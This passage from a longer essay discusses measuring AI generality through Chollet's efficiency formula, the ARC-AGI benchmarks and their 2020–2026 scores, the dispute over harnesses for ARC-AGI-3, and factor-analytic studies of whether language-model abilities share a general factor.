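Nobody can compute the formula exactly for a real system. Like Υ, it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, and the tester would also need the shortest program that drives a car or translates a novel. The choice of reference machine probably affects the formula less than it affects Υ, because switching machines adds a fixed number of bits to a program's length, whereas in Υ it multiplies an environment's weight. A few hundred extra bits hardly matter for a task with a very long solution, but they could matter a lot for a small puzzle.

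Chollet offered the formula as a guide for designing tests, not as the one true definition, and it can serve that purpose without anyone computing it. But a test designed this way produces an ordinary score, and someone then has to argue that the score reflects efficiency.

That argument depends on knowing a system's priors, which are very hard to determine for a language model. Its developers may not know everything in its training data, and outsiders know much less. It is also unclear whether training text counts as priors or experience, since it is part of P if the learner is the finished model but part of E if the learner is the untrained network. This ambiguity mostly doesn't affect the formula, which adds P and E together, but someone still has to estimate the total.

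People are also hard to assess. Chollet would allow a test to assume only *core knowledge*, the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's term for what children are born with or pick up very early. It covers objects that persist and move as wholes, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. Chollet concedes that psychologists have not settled the exact list. Adults who take the test also have decades of experience with shapes and patterns, and nobody adjusts their scores for it.

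Critics may also object that Chollet's measure is centred on people. Turing's imitation game has this problem more severely, because a machine loses by adding too fast, whereas Chollet's formula does not cap scores at the human level. A machine with unfamiliar talents would still score low if they lay outside the measure's scope. Chollet accepts this because he thinks people would not recognise or value intelligence that had nothing in common with their own.

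A more basic objection is that users may not care about efficiency. If a company can buy enough data to make a machine good at nearly every existing job, its customers will be satisfied even if the machine learned each job slowly. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, a statement by the foundation that Chollet launched with Mike Knoop, answers that automating most valuable work is a useful goal but the wrong measure of intelligence. The disagreement matters most for work that does not exist yet. Nobody can collect many examples of a scientific problem that no one has posed, so an efficient learner should have an advantage there.

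### An ARC puzzle

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), along with his definition. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver then gets a new input grid and has two attempts to produce the whole output grid.

In one puzzle from the public training set, the inputs are three squares wide and three high, and the outputs are nine by nine. The following grids use the same rule, with # for a coloured square:

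```
Input      Output

#..        #.. ... ...
.##        .## ... ...
...        ... ... ...

           ... #.. #..
           ... .## .##
           ... ... ...

           ... ... ...
           ... ... ...
           ... ... ...
```

The output has nine blocks, one for each square of the input. If the square is coloured, its block contains a copy of the entire input. Otherwise, the block is empty. Most people see this rule after one or two examples. The puzzle requires no language or arithmetic, and each puzzle has its own rule, so knowing this one does not solve the next.

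The test's design follows from the formula. All solvers get the same few examples, which limits experience, and the puzzles need only core knowledge, which is supposed to equalise priors. If both conditions hold, the percentage of puzzles solved should indicate how efficiently a system learns. Chollet wrote in 2019 that systems with more extensive priors should not take such a test. Large language models very probably have such priors, but their results soon became the most closely watched.

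### Scores from 2020 to 2026

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and that GPT-4o scored only 5% four years later. Basic brute-force search, which tries one combination of operations after another, had reached up to 50% years before. The low scores therefore revealed a weakness in language models, but many of the puzzles did not need much intelligence.

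In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished ARC-AGI puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Two people who tried the original private puzzles had scored 97% and 98%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, called o3 a breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. It also reported that OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it could not tell how much the training had helped.

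ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, with the same format but more complex rules. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. Every puzzle is therefore solvable by some people, but this doesn't show that a typical person would solve them all.

The foundation's annual competition requires programs to run offline on limited hardware and ranks them on 120 fully private puzzles. The winning team in 2025, NVARC, solved 24.03%. Commercial models did better on other unpublished puzzles. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) reported scores of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 31% for Gemini 3 Pro. With added software from the company Poetiq, Gemini 3 Pro reached 54%. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, Poetiq's software has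 the model write a program for each puzzle, runs it, and corrects the errors.

A year later, the test had little room left to measure progress. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the December 2026 competition by solving 91.25% of the private puzzles, and that four teams passed the 85% target.

| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
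| 2020 | GPT-3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 0% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 5% |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, most computing | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% |
| November 2025 | NVARC | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24.03% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Fields Model | ARC-AGI-2, private | 91.25% |

ARC-AGI-1 is now saturated. In ARC Prize's *Results*, the foundation's table of commercial models, ten entries from 2026 all score 98.5%. ARC-AGI-2 still separates weaker models, but the leading ones score within a few points of one another.

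The high scores came from many design choices rather than one discovery. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the 2026 competition's public leaderboard. It runs several copies of an open-source language model, each writing and testing programs for a puzzle in its own workspace. Another component inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder credits the score to these and other choices, including additional training and compression of the model to fit the hardware.

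The foundation looks for puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI, so each version needs replacing when machines improve, as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo warned about IQ items. Chollet's criterion is that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make such tasks any more. That is a sensible rule for when to stop making tests, but a low score on a new version is weak evidence of a machine's general level, because the designers picked tasks that machines of the time did badly on.

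### Cheap solutions and efficient learners

ARC Prize publishes the cost of each solution along with its score, and its *Leaderboard* treats the relation between them as a key measure of efficiency. Cost helps show when a system has relied on brute force. Under a later price list, o3's score of 87.5% would cost $4,560 per puzzle, while a person would solve each puzzle for about $5.

However, Chollet's formula does not include money or computing time, and a cheap system is not necessarily an efficient learner. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program without neural networks that solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. The cost is so low partly because the designers built in pattern-matchers for core knowledge. These are roughly the priors that Chollet thinks a general system should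 have, but they still came from the designers.

CompressARC is efficient in its use of data. It starts with a random network and trains it on a single puzzle, with no other data, by searching for the shortest description of that puzzle. It takes about 20 minutes per puzzle and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. Its success also suggests that the simplest rule is the right one in some ARC puzzles. Chollet's formula, taken literally, might therefore give those puzzles almost no generalisation difficulty.

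Two systems can also learn from the same examples using very different amounts of reasoning. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro needed 96 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one), whereas Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. The ARC Prize Foundation has twice recalculated o3's costs using other models' prices, which changed the reported cost but not how o3 learns. The foundation describes cost as only a starting point for measuring efficiency, which seems about right.

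### Practice for a test of novelty

A private test set prevents a model from memorising the answers, but not from practising on similar puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues believe that models have overfitted to both versions of ARC-AGI. Their best evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation's software gives models each grid as rows of numbers and mentions neither ARC nor colours. Yet while working on a puzzle, the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and referred to magenta as 6, which are the colours ARC's displays use for those numbers. The pairing of numbers and colours is arbitrary, so the model could hardly have worked it out from the puzzle.

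This is strong evidence that Gemini 3 was trained on ARC material, which is unsurprising because the public puzzles had been available since 2019. It does not show that the model had seen the private puzzles or their answers. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the overfitting was deliberate or how much it raised the scores.

Developers can also generate practice puzzles. NVARC relied heavily on synthetic puzzles to train its winning 2025 entry, which NVIDIA describes as a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model. Suppose a team generates 100,000 puzzles, many of which involve mirroring a shape, filling an outline or both. A private puzzle that requires mirroring and then filling is still new to the team, but the network has practised both operations and their combination many times. In Chollet's terms, the network has stronger priors and faces less generalisation difficulty,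 so a correct answer is weaker evidence of efficient learning. Chollet made a similar complaint about CoinRun in 2019, because developers could use its level generator to produce as much training data as they wanted.

Practice does not fully explain high ARC scores. Even a well-practised system has to work out from a few examples which rule applies, and Chollet and colleagues accept that reasoning models have some real ability to adapt. It would also be odd to hold practice against a machine that then solved many other kinds of unfamiliar problems. But ARC scores cannot distinguish a system with that wider ability from one that is only very good at coloured-grid puzzles.

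Limiting the training data would bring the test closer to its original purpose. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch only on ARC puzzles. It solved 44% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set, but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde considers the benchmark far from saturated for systems that don't use language models or large amounts of synthetic data. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter network, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard by the end of 2026. These scores are well below Fields Model's 91.25%, but they are easier to interpret as evidence of efficient learning if the developers disclose all the training data.

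Changing a test's format also reduces the value of practice. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but less than 8% on ARC-AGI-3, whose unfamiliar games also require exploration.

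## ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games that come without rules or a stated goal. ARC-AGI-1 and 2 give the solver worked examples of correct answers, but a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to try things, watch what changes and work out what counts as winning. This is close to the "really general game playing" that Genesereth and Björnsson had thought researchers were unlikely to work on soon. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), designers made every game by hand. When ARC Prize released the test on 25 March 2026, the best commercial models scored below 1%. Less than six months later, one scored 99.9%, though only with software that preserved its reasoning between moves.

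### The games

On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, and takes one action. Depending on the game, the controls include up to five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A newcomer has to discover which shape the keys move, what the guards do and what ends the level.

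The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games with at least six levels each. The first level is an easy introduction that a player may pass by luck, and later levels combine what earlier ones taught. The games assume only core knowledge, such as how objects move and collide. Designers could not use letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go". A language model gets the grid as text, with a short prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

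The foundation wanted to stop developers from practising for this test as it believes they had for the earlier ones, so it made the private games unlike the public ones. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics. Of the 135 games, 25 are public and serve as a demonstration. Another 55 are *semi-private*, and the foundation uses them to test commercial models. These models run on their developers' servers, so there is a small risk that the games will leak. The foundation keeps the last 55 *fully private* for its annual competition.

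The games also have to differ from one another, and the foundation checks this by comparing programs that solve them. For example, if two games each need a 100-line solution, but a single program of 100 lines or fewer solves both, the games are probably too similar. This is a practical version of the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity, since two things that share a short description have a lot in common. The games were also supposed to be unlike existing video games, but this check can't show that because it only compares the test's games with one another.

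Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation accepted only games that at least two of them finished on their first attempt. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the environments therefore means, as with ARC-AGI-2, that some people can solve each one. A game could qualify even if eight of its ten testers failed, although six or more people finished many of the games.

### Scoring by actions

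The score depends on *action efficiency*, which is how few actions an agent needs compared with people who were also playing for the first time. The foundation calculates it as follows:

1. For each level, it ranks the people who finished by how many actions they took, and uses the middle person's count as the human baseline. If two people share the middle, it uses the slower one.
2. It divides the baseline by the agent's count and squares the result. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 1/4 for the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1/100. An unfinished level scores zero.
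3. It averages the levels of each game, with level 2 counting twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on.
4. It takes a plain average over all the games.

Suppose an agent finishes four levels of a five-level game. It matches the baseline on the first and third levels and takes twice as many actions on the second and fourth.

| Level | Weight | Efficiency | Level score | Weight × score |
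|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | unfinished | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **15** | | | **5.5** |

The agent scores 5.5/15, or about 37%. A test that counted only finished levels would have given it 80%. The agent loses a third of the available points on the unfinished level and almost as many by playing slowly on two of the others.

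An agent can earn extra credit by beating the baseline, up to a limit. The version of the paper dated 20 April 2026 is inconsistent about this limit. The text gives a maximum of 115% for a level, but the formula limits efficiency to 1.15 and then squares it, which allows 132%. Under either rule, an agent can score 100% for a game without matching people on every level. If it earns the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game, it can still score 100% after taking about 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level under the text's rule, or about 68% more under the formula. A second limit prevents speed from making up for unfinished levels. An agent that finishes four levels out of five can score at most 10/15, or 67%, for the game.

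Squaring penalises trial and error. In a 2025 preview competition, both top entries relied largely on trying as many actions as possible to find a winning combination. The winner, from Tufa Labs, used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture. It scored 12.58%, but it finished levels by searching efficiently, not necessarily by understanding the game.

Action efficiency measures one part of Chollet's definition of intelligence. Each action gives the agent experience of the game, so an agent that wins in few actions has learned a lot from little experience. But the score doesn't account for the agent's prior knowledge or how much it thinks. A model can reason at length or run its own simulations between actions without losing points.

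The human baseline is easier to match because testers earned $5 for each game they finished and nothing for saving actions, so they had little reason to avoid wasteful moves. But it also leaves out everyone who failed a level, which makes it harder to match. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

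### Scores in 2026

Results depend heavily on the harness that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two harnesses. The *Standard harness* carries forward the notes a model chooses to write in its replies. The *Provider Adapter* also preserves the model's private reasoning from earlier turns and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using them.

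The table gives scores on the semi-private games.

| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
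| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The higher scores for the last three models come from ARC Prize's results table, which does not name the harness. Faisal reports the three models' scores on the Standard harness and attributes the higher scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon to the Provider Adapter. The adapter presumably also produced Fable 5.2's 97.7% and the 99.1% that ARC Prize lists for another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon.

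GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% come from different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. People often compared the two scores, and TNW admits it did so in its own coverage. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

Even the Standard harness changed during the year. When Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%, the foundation announced a new default prompt with an explicit invitation for models to carry notes forward, according to posts collected in ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*. Some of the improvement since March may therefore come from a better prompt, though the new wording probably doesn't explain much of the rise from 0.5% to 81.2%.

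Opus 5's result was the first sign that the test might not stay difficult for models. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model finished five public games that no model had finished before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes how it also translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. ARC Prize credited the improvement to stronger logical reasoning. But Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, slightly below GPT-5.6's 92.5%, so it was not better at every kind of abstract puzzle. It may have been better at exploring or had more practice with similar games, but the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

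Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the foundation's December competition with 72.56% on the fully private games. The system that Frieder describes also entered and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Its agent tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules. It then writes the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and any reusable programs to files it can read later. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, so everything it learned about them during play was in those files or in the text it was working with.

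### The dispute over harnesses

The foundation originally wanted as little software around the model as possible. It argued that a future AGI should not need outside help designed for a particular task, and that a single interface makes different companies' models comparable. It also wanted to keep the programmers' intelligence out of the score. A programmer who knows the games can write useful strategies into the surrounding software, called a harness, and then deserves some of the credit, as Deep Blue's programmers did. To illustrate this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

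An experiment before the launch seemed to support the foundation's position. The foundation had hired researchers to build harnesses using only three of the public games. One team, at Duke University, let the model write code to search its record of past moves. The foundation then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. The Duke harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but the score stayed at 0% on another game, BP35.

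The foundation concluded that the benefits of such harnesses do not carry over to unseen games. The BP35 result does show that the Duke harness was not a general solution. But TR87 was not one of the three games the foundation lists as the researchers' targets, so unless they had worked with something very similar, the 97.1% score on TR87 reflects a benefit that did carry over.

In July, OpenAI raised a different objection, that the standard harness removed information its models normally have. It did not want to add strategies for the games. GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before each reply, and the harness discarded this reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

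OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

Sol's 38.3% on the public games does not show that it is better than Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on the harder semi-private games, though some coverage concluded that it was. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that it leaves company-specific settings out of its scores so that comparisons are fair. The article also describes a disagreement over whether the foundation had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features of Anthropic's. If it had, the shared interface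 was less neutral than it seemed.

The results for GPT-6 Astra favour OpenAI's side of the argument. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much it thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
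| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly affects the score with the Provider Adapter, but it matters a great deal with the Standard harness, where a little reasoning is worse than none. One plausible explanation is that a model with no private reasoning has to work things out in its visible reply, which the harness carries forward, whereas a model that reasons briefly in private loses that work. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, less than the roughly $26,000 for the run that scored 62.7%.

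The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. Human testers could remember their reasoning from one keypress to the next, so a harness that prevents a model from doing the same puts it at a disadvantage. The foundation's objection to specially engineered harnesses also hardly applies to the two settings, because they were not designed for ARC-AGI-3. The foundation had predicted that the best general ideas from harness research would end up in commercial models.

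The Standard harness still usefully measures how well a model chooses what to write down when it will forget the rest. ARC Prize maintains that a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. The choice of harness also affects which model scores higher. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the Standard harness but trails it by 2 when both can keep their reasoning. Since September, ARC Prize has promised to report both results with clear labels, which is a sensible way to settle most of the dispute.

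Its original objection applies much better to harnesses that give a model a method for playing the games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Schema, which makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99% on the public games. Without it, Opus 4.8 had scored only 1.5% on the semi-private games. But anyone can study the public games, and Zeng and colleagues used the second model to rerun every game that scored below 80, then kept the better result. The score shows that a good method can greatly improve a model's performance, but not how well Schema would do on games its designers could not see.

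Newer models can work out some of this method themselves. The foundation also tested GPT-6 Astra in a harness that let it run code. In tu93, the maze with guards, the model wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols, then checked its predictions against what it saw. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers did not even have a scratch pad. That is reasonable for a comparison with people, but the model, rather than an engineer, decided which programs the game required.

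### What a near-perfect score shows

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it did not reach its high scores by trying everything. The foundation had expected machines to still need more exploration than people even after they could finish the games, but it found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

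This is strong evidence that language models can learn small unfamiliar games by playing them. Agent57 needed billions of frames to learn an Atari game, and the XLand agent received a description of its goal. GPT-6 Astra had less practice than Agent57 and no description of its goal. It kept track of what it learned in notes, using a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the effects of controls and the next steps of a plan.

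The result also weakens an argument that the foundation made when it launched the test. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argued that AI models reason well only in areas where they already have a lot of knowledge and where their developers can check answers exactly, and that this limit was a key reason the models fell short of AGI. The games are supposed to require almost no specialised knowledge, so success at them is hard to reconcile with that view.

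The foundation's view could still be right if developers had trained their models on enormous numbers of similar games. They had months to do so after the launch, and each game has a clear win condition, which makes automatic training easier. The differences between the public and private games make this explanation less likely than it was for ARC-AGI-2, but they do not rule it out, because a developer could generate games far more varied than the 25 public ones.

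ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but says it does not show that the model is AGI. The games are small and deterministic, with fixed goals, while the real world is much more complicated and open-ended. Most jobs don't clearly signal when a stage is complete, and mistakes at work may be impossible to undo. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, agreed that the system was impressive. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomed its use of symbolic models of the world, which he had advocated for years. He thought the key unknown was how robust this ability is, and he expected many failures in open-ended real tasks.

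A system can also be efficient in actions but expensive to run. The 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games, whereas the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished. This gap matters more for practical use than for the question of whether a machine can learn a new game, and it will probably shrink as models become cheaper.

Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It will test what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation.

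Invention will be harder to score than a game. The designer of a level knows in advance what counts as winning, but a solution the designer already knows is not new to everybody. Mathematics partly avoids this difficulty because people can check proofs they could not have found. However, machines already do very well at mathematics. The organisers point to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, and they see such results as evidence that AI can work through open problems once somebody has stated them formally. To go beyond that, ARC-AGI-4 may have to give credit for ideas that nobody specified in advance, and the foundation will need a way to decide which of them are good.

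## Whether generality is one ability, a profile or an average

When Google released Gemini 3 in 2025, it published a table of the model's results on nineteen benchmarks. Such tables are now common, and a good score on ARC-AGI-3 adds only one more row. Anyone who wants to know how general a model is still has to decide what the scores show together. They may all reflect one underlying ability, as psychologists often assume about the parts of an IQ test. They may reflect separate abilities that should be reported as a profile, like grades on a school report. Or an average may be the best summary available, whether or not it measures anything in particular.

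### A general factor in language models

Spearman inferred a general factor in people from the correlations between their test scores. Researchers can look for one in machines by treating language models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) notes that this used to be infeasible, because too few models could do anything complex. In outline, the procedure is as follows:

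1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale the columns so that they all vary by the same amount.
2. Find the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This sum is the *first component*.
3. Divide the variation it captures by the total variation.
4. Repeat the calculation on tables of random numbers, to see how large a share would arise by chance.

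Factor analysis, a close relative of this method, also allows for variation peculiar to each test. If *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component's share is

(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*.

Twelve unrelated tests would give a share of 8%. The share rises to 50% if *r* is 0.45, roughly the average for human mental tests, and to 75% if *r* is 0.73.

A single general factor accounts for more of the variation in test scores among language models than among people. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 591 models on twelve tests and found that every correlation between tests was positive, with an average of 0.73. Their general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, against 40 to 50% in people, and they attributed some of the rest to a narrower factor for knowledge and reading. *A Neuropsychologically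 Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models on six kinds of creative task and found one factor that accounted for 81.5% of the variation.

Such strong factors are partly a result of how the models were tested. Ilić and Gignac point out that models do not get tired or anxious, so their tests could be very long, and long tests give more reliable scores. The twelve tests were also rather similar, and none measured spatial ability. The number of factors can also depend on which tests and models are used. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, an earlier study found three factors in language models: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The blog argues that factor analysis is trustworthy only if the tests cover most aspects of intelligence,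 and that psychologists needed decades to assemble such a collection of tests for people.

### Age, size and shared training

Among children aged four to twelve, those with bigger feet read better, because older children have bigger feet and have had more schooling. Language models' scores on different tests could be correlated in the same way, since newer and larger models tend to do better at everything.

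Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, checked how much of the pattern comes from release dates. On five benchmarks, the first component captured 90% of the variation among 19 models. After removing the part of each score that a model's release date predicted, Krakauer found that it still captured 77%. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, ran a similar check for model size on 4,395 models and 19 tasks. Adjusting for the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) reduced the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about the human level.

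Age and size explain part of the general factor, but a good deal remains. Neither adjustment removes the effect of shared training data. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and a developer who cleans that text well may improve scores on history and arithmetic together. Size alone explained between 12% and 52% of the variation on each task, so Kearns seems to go too far in thinking that the dominant factor in earlier studies was mostly a stand-in for size. It could well be a stand-in for size and good training combined.

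Krakauer also argues that the general factor is breaking up as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variation in scores fell from 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among the four latest. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish this. Their scores can vary in at most three independent directions, so the first component would capture at least a third of the variation even if the benchmarks were unrelated.

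Krakauer then subtracted the general component from the five benchmark scores and took the remainders' average correlation of −0.24 as a sign of trade-offs between abilities. But the subtraction alone would produce an average close to −1/4, because the five benchmarks count almost equally in the component and each model's five remainders must therefore add up to roughly zero. The correlations between individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, which suggests at least two narrower groups of skills.

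### One ability or many investments

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes two situations that would produce much the same correlations between benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs success at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers work on them all because customers want them all.

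In Epoch's data the first component captured about half of the variation. A much smaller second component separated models that were good at acting as agents from models that were good at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models of 2024 and 2025 were at one end of this component, so Epoch named it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agentic programming, and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. Epoch treats this as only slight evidence for the contingent world, because the component was barely larger than chance would produce. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) found, across hundreds of models, that different skills benefit from different ways of allocating computing power, which also counts against the simplest deep picture.

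Correlations between skills across finished models cannot settle the question. A better experiment would train a model on one skill and measure the others before and after. Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that nobody has trained them for, but outsiders do not know what the models were trained on.

A general factor also describes only differences between models, so it cannot show that every model lacks some ability. If every model in a sample were blind, they would all score zero on a vision test, and the factor would be as strong as before. Ilić and Gignac accept something like this, since they follow a proposal that "artificial general intelligence" should refer to the pattern of correlations, which can exist among weak systems as well as strong ones. This definition is consistent with how psychologists use "general intelligence", but it does not help someone who wants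 to know what a particular model can and cannot do.

### Levels and domains

A profile addresses that question more directly. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*, which separates performance (how well a system does) from generality (the range of tasks it does well). The performance levels are "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person), "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" (the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults), and "superhuman". A system receives a level either for a narrow task, as Deep Blue did at "virtuoso", or for a wide range of tasks. *AGI Defined*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Morris and colleagues rated the large models of the time as "emerging AGI".

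This two-way classification makes it harder to mistake a machine that excels at chess for a general one. But Fletcher and Khan (2026) observe in *Pathways to AGI* that it leaves open which tasks should count.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which summarises a century of factor analysis of human tests. The theory puts a general factor at the top, broad abilities below it and many narrow abilities below those. The paper uses ten broad domains worth ten points each. It leaves out six physical or sensory domains, such as touch and smell, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes.

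| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

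These scores are out of date. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only those two models. Current models would very probably do better at on-the-spot reasoning, since Hendrycks and colleagues count the ARC puzzles as a test of it, and these puzzles were once hard for models but are now nearly solved.

The framework is a list of tasks with examples, and anyone can grade a system by trying the tasks on it. Because the test has no fixed questions, developers cannot easily train for it, which is an advantage over most benchmarks. But two careful graders may arrive at different totals.

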